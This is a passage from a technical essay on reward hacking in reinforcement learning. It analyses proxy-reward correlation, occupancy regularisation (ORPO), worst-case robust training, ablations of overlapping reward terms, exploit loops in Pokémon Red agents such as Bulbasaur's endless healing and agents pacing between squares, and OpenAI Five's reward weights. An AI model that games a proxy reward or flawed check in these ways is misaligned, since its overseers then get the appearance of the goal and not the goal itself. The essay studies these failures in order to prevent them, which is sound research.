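If the designer adds a duplicate of S, the sum becomes T + 2S, and its correlation with T falls to 2/√7, or about 0.76. Suppose the agent finds a trick that raises S by 1.5 and lowers T by 2. The trick lowers the original sum by 0.5 but raises the new sum by 1, so the duplicate gives the agent an incentive to use it.

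Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. Besides traffic, they used a simulated pandemic, in which the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy omits the political cost. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy gives insulin and the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin over health. The fourth test trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The fifth was a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes appear watered. In every case the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy alone drove the true reward well below the base policy's.

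None of these failures depends on double counting, as shown by the reward formulas that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives for the same environments. In traffic, the proxy and the true reward each have three terms, with the same weights. Both include acceleration and the gap between cars, but the proxy's third term is speed, a poor substitute for the commuting time in the true reward. In the pandemic, the proxy lacks a term for political cost that has a weight of 10 in the true reward.

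### Keeping the agent near familiar behaviour

Human drivers hardly ever stop and stay on an on-ramp, so a correlation measured on human driving is weak evidence of what happens when cars do stop there. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for spending time in situations that are rare under the base policy, a kind of penalty called *regularisation*.

A policy's *occupancy measure* is the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence compares the new policy's occupancy measure with the base policy's. It equals the ratio of the new policy's share to the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's time, minus 1. The divergence is zero if the two measures are identical and infinite if the new policy does something that the base policy never does.

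Let G be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy and D the gain in true reward, each in units of its own standard deviation under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, when χ² is finite,

D ≥ [G − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

When r = 0.8, G = 1 and χ² = 1.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.41 standard deviations. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound drops to −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The same gain in the proxy therefore guarantees a gain in the true reward only if the agent's behavior stays close enough to what is familiar.

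The algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises the proxy return minus a penalty of σ√(1 − r²) × √χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The penalty grows as the correlation r weakens. In the example of T and S, the duplicate raises √(1 − r²) from 0.5 to about 0.65. Calculating χ² directly is infeasible in a large environment, so the researchers estimate it from the output of a second network, which they train to tell the new policy's steps from the base policy's. PPO then trains the agent on the adjusted reward.

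Developers of language models already use a related penalty, the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the new and old models' choices of words. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often the policies reach each situation, as well as what they choose there, because small changes in choices can add up. In the diabetes simulator, one policy gave slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy. Its actions stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

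ORPO also replaces KL divergence with χ² divergence, which increases more sharply when a policy often does something the base policy rarely does. Suppose a policy spends half its time on a behaviour that the base policy engages in 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base. The KL divergence is 1.6 and χ² is 24. If the base policy engages in the behaviour only 0.01 per cent of the time, KL rises to 3.9 and χ² to about 2,500. ORPO's penalty uses the square root of χ², so it is ten times as large in the second case as in the first.

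The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, using the best strength for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
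| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

(For the language model, a penalty on occupancy and a penalty on actions amount to the same thing, since each answer counts as a single action.)

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but the χ² occupancy penalty usually raised the true reward more. In traffic and glucose control, it closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task it closed only 11 per cent, and a KL penalty on the states visited did slightly better.

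These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that easily would need a proxy less. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any r strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves on the base policy in both proxy and true reward, yet the lower bound never rises above zero. In such an environment, the method can keep the agent from doing worse than the base policy without helping it do better.

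For reward shaping in games, the choice of base policy is a bigger obstacle. The designer wants the agent to explore parts of the game that the base policy has never reached, but a penalty for unfamiliar states discourages this. If the base policy never wins, the task reward doesn't vary and r is undefined. ORPO suits a designer who already has a decent policy, such as a model of human driving, and wants to improve it safely.

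### Preparing for the worst reward

ORPO still trains the agent on one proxy. Liu and colleagues instead consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If the true reward is in this set, the agent will do at least as well on it as on the worst one.

To find the worst reward, scale everything to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Any reward in the set is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times some function that is uncorrelated with the proxy. An imaginary adversary can't change the first part, so a policy with a proxy gain of G is sure of rG. But the adversary is free to choose the uncorrelated function, and picks the one that most penalises the way in which the agent has departed from the base policy. The size of that departure is √χ². Part of it, of size G, lies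 in the direction of the proxy, so by Pythagoras the adversary can penalise what remains, √(χ² − G²). The worst case is

rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

With r = 0.8, G = 1 and χ² = 1.25, this formula guarantees a gain of 0.50, compared with 0.41 from the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues. With χ² = 4, the values are −0.24 and −0.25, so the advantage nearly disappears when the agent strays far from the base policy. The formula still requires the base policy to have visited every situation the agent visits. Otherwise, the correlation does not limit the adversary, and the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

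An unrestricted adversary can choose absurd rewards and make the agent too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a second version for designers who know which terms make up the true reward but not their weights. In traffic, the true reward might be a weighted sum of commuting time, acceleration and the gap between cars. The adversary then chooses only the weights, which cannot be negative. This version fits summed rewards most closely, and the designer can see from the adversary's weights which terms leave the policy most exposed.

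Liu and colleagues trained each policy in the same five environments with five random seeds. The version with a free adversary had the best worst-case scores, and the version with known terms scored best when the adversary could choose only weights. Both remained competitive on the true reward. In the traffic and pandemic environments, the researchers also sampled 1,000 sets of weights at each of several correlation levels. The policies trained against a free adversary did better than ORPO, with high average rewards and low variance over a wide range of levels.

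Some of ORPO's disadvantage came from how it was run. The original software updated the network that estimates occupancy only a few times per round, which left it too inaccurate to keep the agent out of unfamiliar states. When Liu and colleagues trained that network more thoroughly, ORPO's worst-case scores improved and the agent entered far fewer states that the base policy had never visited. The new methods are therefore more fairly compared with this improved ORPO, which still scored lower than they did in the worst case.

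The worst-case scores also deserve some caution, because the new methods maximise this quantity, so we would expect them to score well on it. When a policy visited situations that the base policy had never seen, the researchers left those episodes out of the score and separately reported how much time the policy spent there. They had little choice, since the worst case is otherwise unlimited, but an exploit is most likely to appear in those situations. They detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose tests, but they concede that the network may have missed them.

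A designer also has to choose r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Unlike tuning ORPO, this doesn't use the true reward. But if the true correlation is lower than the chosen r, the true reward lies outside the set and the guarantee no longer holds.

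The version with known terms depends on the designer listing the right ones. When Liu and colleagues scored it on true rewards with terms that were absent from training, its performance declined, while the performance of the version with a free adversary declined only slightly. They did not run the version with known terms on the glucose or language-model tests, where the reward has only one term.

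### Removing a term to find the cause

None of these methods shows whether overlap caused a particular exploit. To test that, a designer can remove the overlapping term, keep every other weight the same, and train the agent again. If the exploit persists, the overlap did not cause it.

If the exploit disappears, the removed term might have been enough to cause it on its own. The designer should therefore put that term back, remove the one it overlaps with, and retrain. Here is the coin loop again with γ = 0.99, where looping beats finishing if looping is worth more than 6.05.

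| Pay per lap (coin term + score term) | Loop with both terms | Coin term alone | Score term alone | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.2 | 9.75 | 4.88 | 4.88 | The two together |
| 0.3 + 0.1 | 9.75 | 7.31 | 2.44 | The coin term |
| 0.3 + 0.3 | 14.63 | 7.31 | 7.31 | Either term |

The first two rows have the same total, so an agent trained on both terms would behave identically in each. The rows differ only in what happens when a term is removed. In the last row, the terms overlap and the agent is rewarded twice, but removing either term alone leaves the exploit in place, so the designer has to fix both.

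The other weights have to stay fixed during the test. If the designer removes the score term in the first row and then doubles the coin term to keep the total the same, the loop is again worth 9.75, and the designer wrongly concludes that the overlap wasn't the cause. Training software that rescales the summed reward to a standard size can have a similar effect without the designer noticing. The discount factor also has to stay fixed, because at 0.995 the coin term alone is enough to make the agent prefer the loop.

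An exploit can also disappear because the agent has become worse at the game. If the removed term was what led the agent to the room with the coin, the retrained agent may never find the loop, even though looping would still earn more under the remaining reward. The designer can check for this without any training by taking recordings of an agent looping and an agent finishing, and recalculating both returns without the term. If looping still earns the higher return, another agent could learn to exploit it even though the retrained one hasn't. This calculation only compares recorded behaviours, so it can't rule out an exploit that nobody has recorded. Retraining with several random seeds can reveal some of these exploits, but each seed requires a full training run.

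## Pokémon Red: two studies of a summed reward

In Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game, the player trains a party of up to six creatures, also called Pokémon. The player walks through towns, forests and caves, catches wild Pokémon and battles other trainers. Winning a battle gives a Pokémon experience, which raises its level and makes it stronger. Pokémon also lose health in battles, and a Pokémon with no health left faints. The player can restore health with a potion or at a Poké Center, a kind of clinic. If the whole party faints, the player blacks out and wakes up at the last Poké Center visited, or at home if they haven't visited one.

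Many of the events a designer might reward in this game happen together. A single battle can advance the story, raise a Pokémon's level and change its health. In *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pleines, Addis and colleagues trained agents on a sum of four reward terms, then retrained them with single terms removed. One of their agents spent its episodes healing itself in a cave and never reached the next town.

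### The agent and its task

Pleines and colleagues limited the task to roughly the first fifth of the game and divided it into seven milestones. The agent has to reach Viridian Forest, beat Brock (the first gym leader), reach the cave of Mt. Moon, cross it to Cerulean City, beat Misty (the second gym leader) there, complete a quest for a character called Bill, and defeat a thief. The agent starts after an early errand that would have made it retrace its steps. The baseline agent has a Squirtle, a water Pokémon with an advantage over Brock's rock Pokémon.

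The agent sees a shrunken greyscale screen, a map of the squares it has visited, the health and level of each Pokémon in its party, and a list of completed events. It doesn't see the species of its Pokémon or the moves they know. At each step it presses one of seven buttons. An episode lasts 10,240 steps, plus 2,048 for every event the agent completes.

The researchers used PPO with a discount factor of 0.997. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds, and each run took about 36 hours. They tested each run on 30 episodes at each of 25 points during training and reported the results from the point with the most milestones.

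With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, the agent has an effective horizon of roughly 333 steps. The baseline agent takes about 5,600 steps to beat Brock and 25,300 to reach Cerulean City, so the discounted value of both rewards is close to zero at the start of the game. The agent has to rely on smaller rewards that come sooner. Skilled human players completed all seven milestones in each of 30 playthroughs, taking about 16,800 steps on average. No version of the agent averaged more than 4.6 milestones.

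### Four terms and what they pay for

The *event term* pays 2 for each completed event, such as an important trainer battle or a step in a quest. The *navigation term* pays 0.005 for each map square that the agent visits for the first time in an episode. The *healing term* pays whenever health goes up, in proportion to the share of each Pokémon's health restored:

healing reward = 2.5 × Σ (health after − health before) / maximum health

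The *level term* depends on L, the total of all the levels in the party:

level score = 0.5 × min(L, 22 + (L − 22)/4)

Each level is worth 0.5 until the party's levels total 22, and 0.125 after that. Pleines and colleagues chose 22 as a reasonable level for facing Misty, and lowered the rate beyond it to discourage the agent from fighting wild Pokémon just to gain levels. But the threshold applies to the party's total, so four Pokémon at level 6 already exceed it. The agent presumably receives the increase in this score, because they say that picking the first Pokémon brings an immediate level reward.

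The terms partly overlap. Every level-up increases the healing term as well as the level term, because a Pokémon's health rises with its level. If the level-up comes from an important trainer battle, the event term increases too. Suppose a level-up adds 2 points of health to a Pokémon whose maximum is 32, and the party's total level is below 22.

| What happens | Event | Level | Healing | Total |
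|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important trainer battle, no level-up | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Important trainer battle with a level-up | 2 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 2.66 |
| Wild battle with a level-up | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| One Pokémon healed from nothing to full | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Double counting raises the reward for the trainer battle by a third, which probably does little harm, since the agent has to win such battles to progress. The full heal in the last row is a bigger problem, because even without any overlap between reward terms, it earns more than a quest event and the same as 500 new squares.

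A quest event happens once, but a Pokémon can lose and regain health throughout the game. The healing term rewards gains in health without penalizing losses, which is the same flaw as in the bicycle agent's progress reward. Damage therefore helps the agent, because it can earn reward by regaining the lost health.

### Bulbasaur and the bats

Most versions of the agent start with Squirtle, but Pleines and colleagues also trained one that starts with Bulbasaur. Bulbasaur can learn Leech Seed, a move that drains the opponent's health every turn and gives it to Bulbasaur. Mt. Moon is full of Zubats, wild bats that can use Leech Life to drain Bulbasaur's health and heal themselves. When the two fight, each keeps healing at the other's expense, so the battle can go on almost forever. The agent learned to seek out these fights and collect a healing reward again and again. When Bulbasaur was close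 to fainting, the agent took it to a Poké Center, which earned another healing reward.

This agent healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for the baseline. It reached Mt. Moon in 94 per cent of episodes but never reached Cerulean City, on the far side, which the baseline agent reached in 85 per cent.

By a rough calculation, each heal needed to earn only a little reward for the loop to be worthwhile. When Pleines and colleagues removed the healing term, the Bulbasaur agent completed 6.2 more events per episode and visited about 2,500 more squares. At 2 per event and 0.005 per square, it earned about 25 more from these two terms. The agent with the healing term missed out on that 25 but made 391 more heals. If each of those restored just 2.6 per cent of one Pokémon's health, the extra healing reward would roughly equal the 25 it lost, ignoring discounting and any difference in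 levels.

Discounting further increases the loop's value relative to later quest rewards. Under the episode-length rule, 399 heals average about one every 180 steps, or more often if events from before the starting point don't add time. If each heal restored a fifth of Bulbasaur's health at that rate, the loop would have a discounted value of 0.70 at any moment. A quest event worth 2 would have to be within about 350 steps to match it. Without the healing term, the Bulbasaur agent needed nearly 46,000 steps to reach Cerulean City when it got there at all.

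Double counting contributes little to this loop. Neither side faints during the fight, so Bulbasaur gains no experience and the level term adds nothing. Fighting a wild bat is not a quest event, and the agent visits no new squares during battle. Only the healing term adds reward, so the exploit depends on a single term, as did the corridor agent's trick with the key.

Removing the healing term stopped the loop. Heals fell from 399 to 9 per episode, and the share of episodes that reached Cerulean City rose from zero to 26 per cent. That is still far below the baseline's 85 per cent, because Bulbasaur is a weaker choice for this part of the game. It learns its grass attack, Vine Whip, only at level 15 and can use it ten times before it needs a rest, so it tends to run out of attacks in Mt. Moon. With the healing term removed from both agents, Squirtle reached Cerulean City in 91 per cent of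 episodes, so the exploit does not explain most of the gap between the Bulbasaur agent and the baseline.

### Healing at home, and the cost of removing the term

Pleines and colleagues found a different healing loop in three other experiments. In at least one of the five runs of each experiment, the agent stayed near its home town, fought wild Pokémon, and went back to the player's mother, who heals the party for free. The agent started with Charmander, a fire Pokémon, in one experiment, chose its own starter in another, and had a gated recurrent unit, a form of memory, in the third.

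Overlap between the reward terms could have contributed. An agent that wins fights against wild Pokémon gains levels, and each level adds reward through two terms before the agent collects the healing term again when the mother heals its party. The level term shrinks once the party's total level passes 22, though, so in a long episode healing was probably the main incentive. Testing this would require training an agent with the healing term but without the level term. Pleines and colleagues removed the level term only from the baseline, which did not have the problem.

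They removed the healing term from five versions of the agent. The "fast" version in the table below is a Squirtle agent that plays with quick text and no battle animations, so it wastes fewer steps.

| Agent | Beat Brock, with the term | Beat Brock, without | Reached Cerulean City, with the term | Reached Cerulean City, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (Squirtle) | 99% | 99% | 85% | 91% |
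| Fast | 98% | 97% | 93% | 73% |
| Charmander | 69% | 94% | 53% | 88% |
| Chooses its starter | 79% | 97% | 75% | 45% |
| Bulbasaur | 95% | 97% | 0% | 26% |

Removing the healing term helped most where agents had been stuck at home, because more of them then reached Brock, but it hurt progress later in the game. Without the term, none of the five versions completed Bill's quest, and the baseline's rate of beating Misty fell from 27 to 7 per cent. Overall, the baseline completed 4.19 milestones with the term and 3.94 without it. The difference is about twice its standard error, which is fairly weak evidence from five runs of each.

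Pleines and colleagues attribute the harm from removing the healing term to where the agent wakes up after a blackout. With the term, the baseline agent visited a Poké Center 19 times per episode, so when its party fainted it woke up nearby. The agent trained without it almost never visited one, blacked out about ten times per episode, and had to walk back from its home town each time. The healing term taught the agent a useful habit that no other term rewarded.

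A high heal count doesn't prove exploitation. The human players healed 23 times per playthrough, almost twice as often as the baseline agent. The fast agent visited Poké Centers 111 times per episode on average, with a standard deviation of 134 across runs, so it probably went there constantly in one or two runs. The fast agent still reached Cerulean City more often than any other version. Bulbasaur's 399 heals count as exploitation because they came with no progress.

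### Was the level term redundant?

The baseline did best without the level term, completing 4.60 milestones compared with 4.19 with it. Pleines and colleagues suggest that the agent didn't need the term because early trainer battles supply enough experience. If so, the level term rewarded the agent for something it already did to earn the event reward, as one would expect from overlapping terms.

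The levels themselves support this. The strongest Pokémon in the party reached level 27.45 on average without the term and 27.52 with it. The term was also a small part of the total. From the party sizes and levels, it paid the baseline agent somewhere between 12 and 20 over a whole episode. The event term probably paid about 77. (The baseline finished with 52 completed events, but an agent that hardly moved also had 13, so about that many seem to predate the start.)

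But the level term clearly increased the average party size, from 1.58 Pokémon to 3.48, because each catch raises the party's total level. If that total is 10 and the agent catches a Pokémon at level 8, the term adds 4 to the reward, as much as two quest events. The term was redundant as a reward for getting stronger, but it did encourage the agent to catch Pokémon. Catching takes time, so removing the term may have helped because the agent was less distracted. Pleines and colleagues expect a party of one or two to become a serious handicap later in the game.

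The improvement may also be chance, so these runs are poor evidence that the level term made the agent play worse. The standard deviation across runs was 0.7 without the level term and 0.2 with it. With five runs each, the difference of 0.41 has a standard error of about 0.33, so a gap this large could easily appear between two equally good rewards. Reporting the best of 25 test points also favors whichever version fluctuates more. Pleines and colleagues acknowledge that training was unstable and that standard deviations, if drawn on their graphs, would make the versions hard to tell apart. The fall in party size, however, is about seven times its standard error, which is good evidence that the level term made the agent catch Pokémon.

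### Too much exploring, and too little

Without the navigation term, the agent visited 35 squares and completed no milestones. With the term multiplied by ten, it completed 1.04 milestones on average and beat Brock in only 4 per cent of episodes. Each new square then earned a reward of 0.05, so 40 new squares earned as much as one quest event. Oddly, this agent also visited fewer squares than the baseline, about 3,300 compared with 4,300.

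The rule for episode length may explain this. Only events extend an episode, so an agent that prefers walking to quests runs out of time early. When Pleines and colleagues gave every episode a fixed length of 81,920 steps, the agent with the larger navigation term did reach Cerulean City, avoiding battles and menus to save steps for walking. The same weights therefore produced quite different behaviour under a different time limit, so it is hard to judge any one weight on its own.

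The event term gives the same reward of 2 for accepting a potion from a passer-by as for beating Misty, although the potion is optional and beating Misty is a major goal. The agent often skipped Misty, and Pleines and colleagues suggest that critical events may need a larger reward. Bill's quest shows that rewarding an event isn't always enough. The fast agent visited Bill's house in 71 per cent of episodes but finished his quest in 19 per cent. The quest takes three interactions in the right order, and leaving the house resets it. The agent with memory visited in only 49 per cent of episodes but nearly always finished the quest when it did.

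### Why the agent chose Charmander

The agent that could choose its own starter consistently picked Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. Picking a starter is rewarded twice, once for completing an event and once for adding the starter's level to the party. Both rewards are the same for all three starters, so this double counting gives the agent no reason to prefer Charmander.

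Pleines and colleagues attribute the preference for Charmander to discounting. Charmander is the closest starter, while Squirtle takes one more button press to reach and Bulbasaur two. If the starter is at level 5, picking it gives a reward of 2 for the event and 2.5 for the levels, or 4.5 in total. Each step of delay reduces the value of that reward by 0.3 per cent, or 0.0135. The reward of 2 for beating Brock comes more than 3,000 steps later, so it is worth at most 0.00024 when the agent chooses. Even if Squirtle were certain to beat Brock and Charmander certain to lose, saving one button press would be worth more than fifty times as much as the win.

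A single reward for picking a starter would have had the same effect, since a one-step delay would reduce the discounted reward by 0.006 with the event term alone. Charmander's position may also have mattered because an agent pressing buttons at random is more likely to find the nearest starter first, but the experiment can't separate this effect from discounting.

### PokeRL and the pacing agent

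In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) worked on a much shorter stretch of the game. They trained separate agents to leave the player's house, to walk to the tall grass outside the first town, and to win the first battle against a rival. Their early agents, trained with PPO, wasted most of their time. Some paced between two squares and collected small rewards for movement. Others pressed the A button repeatedly, and one learned to save the game.

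Some of the agent's behavior came from the controls rather than the rewards. In Pokémon Red, pressing a direction turns the character to face that way, and pressing it again moves the character. The original software counted one press as a step, so the agent spun on the spot. Mudireddy and Patibandla fixed this by making each movement action press the button twice.

Their reward for the three tasks has a long list of positive terms:

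| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving to a new tile | 1.0 |
| Distance moved | 0.2 per unit |
| Visiting a position for the first time | 0.5 |
| Moving to a new map | 10 |
| Entering a map for the first time in the episode | 5 |
| Reaching a large unexplored region | 2 |
| Entering tall grass | 20 |
| Starting a battle | 10 |
| Catching a Pokémon or winning the rival battle | 50 |

Several of these terms reward the same step. An agent that walks onto a tile it has never visited earns 1.0 for the new tile, 0.2 for the distance and 0.5 for the first visit, for a total of 1.7. If the step also takes it into a map it hasn't entered before, it earns another 15.

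The severity of the overlap depends on what "new tile" means. If it means a tile the agent has never visited, the terms worth 1.0 and 0.5 reward the same event. If it means any tile other than the one the agent was standing on, every step of pacing earns 1.2. "New map" is just as unclear. If every change of map counts, going up and down the stairs in the player's house earns 10 each way, so one round trip earns as much as reaching the tall grass. Mudireddy and Patibandla don't report an agent that did this.

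As with Bulbasaur, the loop needs only one term, since the distance term alone rewards pacing. At 0.2 per step, an agent that paces for 100 steps earns 20 before discounting, the same as for reaching the tall grass. With PokeRL's discount factor of 0.999, pacing forever would be worth about 200, four times the reward for winning the battle. A step limit reduces this total, and the early agents may have trained on different weights from those in the final list.

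### Penalties in layers

Mudireddy and Patibandla kept the positive terms and added penalties for repetition. The agent loses a little reward when it visits the same tile more than three times in an episode, and more after five visits. One detector looks for repeated patterns in the last 20 actions, such as alternating between two buttons, and another checks whether the agent keeps returning to the same small area. Pressing the same button repeatedly incurs a penalty of 0.1 after three presses in a row and another 0.2 beyond five. The agent earns a small bonus for breaking out of a pattern or using at least four different actions. The researchers also removed the Start and Select buttons.

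The penalties overlap too. An agent that stands still and presses A can incur separate penalties for repeating a button, not moving and repeating a pattern, so the individual amounts don't show the total penalty for this behaviour. This may be why the first version failed. Its large penalties made the total reward per episode strongly negative and training collapsed, so Mudireddy and Patibandla cut them to about a tenth of their size.

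They then compared 1,000 episodes from before the anti-loop system with 1,000 from after. They counted an episode as a loop episode if the agent visited one position more than ten times or if the pattern detector fired more than 20 times. The share of loop episodes fell from 41.2 to 4.7 per cent.

This is a large drop, but the measure is very close to what the agent is penalized for. It counts tiles visited more than ten times and how often the pattern detector fires, and the agent is already penalized for visiting a tile more than three times and for triggering the detector. So the result mainly shows that PPO learned to avoid the penalties. An agent that walked aimlessly around a large circuit could still count as normal if it passed each tile fewer than ten times.

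The figures on button presses are similarly limited, since an agent can use its buttons evenly and still play badly. Movement rose from 27.2 to 68.2 per cent of all actions after Mudireddy and Patibandla added the penalties for repeated presses and removed the two buttons. They also report that the entropy of the actions, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads them, rose from 1.21 to 1.82 bits. The earlier figure is hard to reconcile with their own percentages. Before the change, 32.1 per cent of actions were presses of A, 28.4 per cent did nothing and 27.2 per cent were movement, which implies an entropy of at least 1.9 bits. An average over shorter stretches of play could be lower, but they don't describe one.

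Success at the tasks would be a better test, but the paper reports it only for the finished system. The agent left the house in about 65 per cent of episodes, reached the tall grass in about 60 per cent and won the rival battle in about half. Without the same figures for an agent that had no penalties, it's impossible to know whether fewer loops led to more success.

One cleaner comparison, on the task of reaching the tall grass, changed what the agent could see. A version that also received a map of the tiles it had visited reached 48.1 different positions per episode, compared with 34.2 for the version without the map, and its ratio of steps to different positions was 3.1 instead of 4.8. Some of the aimless walking therefore came from the agent having no record of where it had been, and better reward weights alone might not have fixed it.

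### A disagreement about the number of terms

Mudireddy and Patibandla describe the reward used by Pleines and colleagues as having "more than 25 components", but Pleines and colleagues list four. Twenty-five terms could overlap in far more ways than four, and removing them one at a time would reveal much less about that overlap.

The larger number may come from a separate project, involving some of the same people, to train an agent to finish the whole game. *The Environment*, a page on that project's website, includes code that tracks which signs, characters, doors and hidden objects the agent has come across, and where it has tried to cut down trees or cross water. The tracking code doesn't prove that the agent earns reward for these things, but *Results*, another page on the site, mentions "many of the in-game knowledge rewards" and describes the reward for visiting particular maps as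 the team's least favourite addition. Mudireddy and Patibandla may have combined details of the two projects, since they also credit Pleines and colleagues with a 72 by 80 map of visited squares, whereas the published one is 48 by 48.

The whole-game project shows that a long list of rewards does not always leave the agent stuck in a loop. Its agent could finish the game with some scripted help, including unlimited money and automatic solutions to certain puzzles. The team wanted to drop many of the rewards but thought training would be slower without them. They do not report how much the terms overlapped or whether the agent exploited any of them.

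### Removing two terms at once

Neither study measured the correlation between its reward terms. Pleines and colleagues could have done so without further training, since each version of their agent played 150 test episodes at every test point. Recording the reward from each term in each episode would have shown, for example, whether healing rewards rose or fell with event rewards as the Bulbasaur agent settled into its loop.

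Neither study removed two terms at once, and Mudireddy and Patibandla did not remove any of their positive terms even one at a time. Pleines and colleagues report three of the four results needed to test whether the healing and level terms overlap. The baseline completed 4.19 milestones with both terms, 4.60 without the level term and 3.94 without the healing term. If the two effects add up, removing both terms should give 4.60 + 3.94 − 4.19, or 4.35. A result well above or below this would mean that the effect of one term depends on the other.

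Five runs would probably be too few to show it, because with standard deviations like those in the study, only a departure of about 0.8 milestones or more would stand out from chance. The Bulbasaur loop would be much easier to test, because 399 heals is so far from the normal number. Five runs of 36 hours each, with the healing term kept and the level term removed, should be enough to show whether the loop still occurs.

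## Dota 2, boat racing and other games

OpenAI Five is a system that plays the team game Dota 2. Its designers adjusted reward weights by hand when two terms rewarded the same event, and as a result gave two of their reward terms negative weights. Neither Pokémon Red study reports changing a weight for this reason.

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, who earns gold and experience by killing enemy heroes and creeps, which are weak computer-controlled soldiers. Gold buys equipment, and experience raises the hero's level. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. A typical game lasts 45 minutes, or about 20,000 steps for the agent, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019).

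OpenAI trained its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, with PPO for ten months, mostly against copies of itself. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against teams from the public.

### A negative reward for killing

The reward has 21 entries. Team members who knew the game wrote them at the start of the project and made only minor changes later. These are the ones that matter most for overlap:

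| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Ancient's health falling from full to zero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero |
| Losing all of one's own health | −2 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
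| Landing the last hit on a creep | −0.16 | The hero |

In Dota 2, a hero who kills an enemy receives gold and experience, and the agent earns reward for both. Berner and colleagues explain that this reward was already very high, so they gave kills negative weights to reduce the total. Someone who read only the weights might wrongly conclude that the designers wanted a peaceful agent.

That total depends on how much gold and experience the game awards for a kill, which changed from version to version. According to *How Kill Gold Works in Dota 2*, a player's guide, the killer receives 110 gold plus 8 for each of the victim's levels, and more if the victim was on a killing streak. *Product Update* (2018), from the game's publisher, Valve, gives the formula for additional gold shared by the heroes involved in the kill. For experience, Esports Tales' *Dota 2 7.20 update* gives 40 plus 0.14 times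 the victim's experience, divided by the number of killers. OpenAI Five played matches on that version in early 2019.

Take a victim at level 6 with 2,500 experience, no streak, and an average amount of wealth for its team. A hero who kills this victim alone gets about 296 gold and 390 experience, if its own team isn't behind. The reward is

296 × 0.006 + 390 × 0.002 − 0.6 = 1.77 + 0.78 − 0.6 = 1.95

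Without the offset it would be 2.55. The next table shows the same calculation for a kill that five heroes share and for a much stronger victim, at level 19 with 20,000 experience.

| Kill | From gold | From experience | Without offset | With offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 6, one killer | 1.77 | 0.78 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Level 6, five killers (reward of the hero who lands the kill) | 1.07 | 0.16 | 1.23 | 0.63 |
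| Level 19, one killer | 2.71 | 5.68 | 8.39 | 7.79 |

The offset removes about a quarter of the reward in the first case, half in the second and 7 per cent in the third. A fixed offset can correct double counting only roughly when the overlapping reward varies this much. The hero who lands the kill still earns a positive reward, about 0.2 even when five heroes kill a level-1 victim with no experience.

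The offset for last hits is harder to understand. Berner and colleagues write that it reduces the total reward for a last hit to about 0.4. A common creep was worth 35 to 40 gold, judging by the share of that gold that Esports Tales reports for another event. Dota 2 Wiki's *Experience points*, which describes a later version, gives 57 experience. With those amounts, the total is 0.34 before the offset and 0.18 after it, so one of the published figures may be wrong, unless creeps gave very different amounts of gold and experience during training.

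The overlap is also smaller than it looks, because heroes gain experience from a nearby creep's death even when an ally kills it. Only the gold, worth about 0.22, depends on landing the last hit. If −0.16 is the right weight for a last hit, an agent gained only about 0.07 more by landing it than by leaving it to an allied creep.

The designers left another overlap in place. Destroying the ancient ends the game, so a team that does it collects 5 for the building's health and 5 for the win. This double counting raises the reward for winning, which is what the designers wanted agents to do.

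### Subtracting, sharing and scaling

Berner and colleagues made three more adjustments, for other reasons, and they affect overlap in different ways.

OpenAI Five's designers subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. Dota 2 is a zero-sum game, in which whatever helps one team hurts the other, and the subtraction makes the reward zero-sum too. If two copies of the agent played each other and took turns killing heroes to collect gold, their rewards would cancel out, so they couldn't both gain by prolonging the game.

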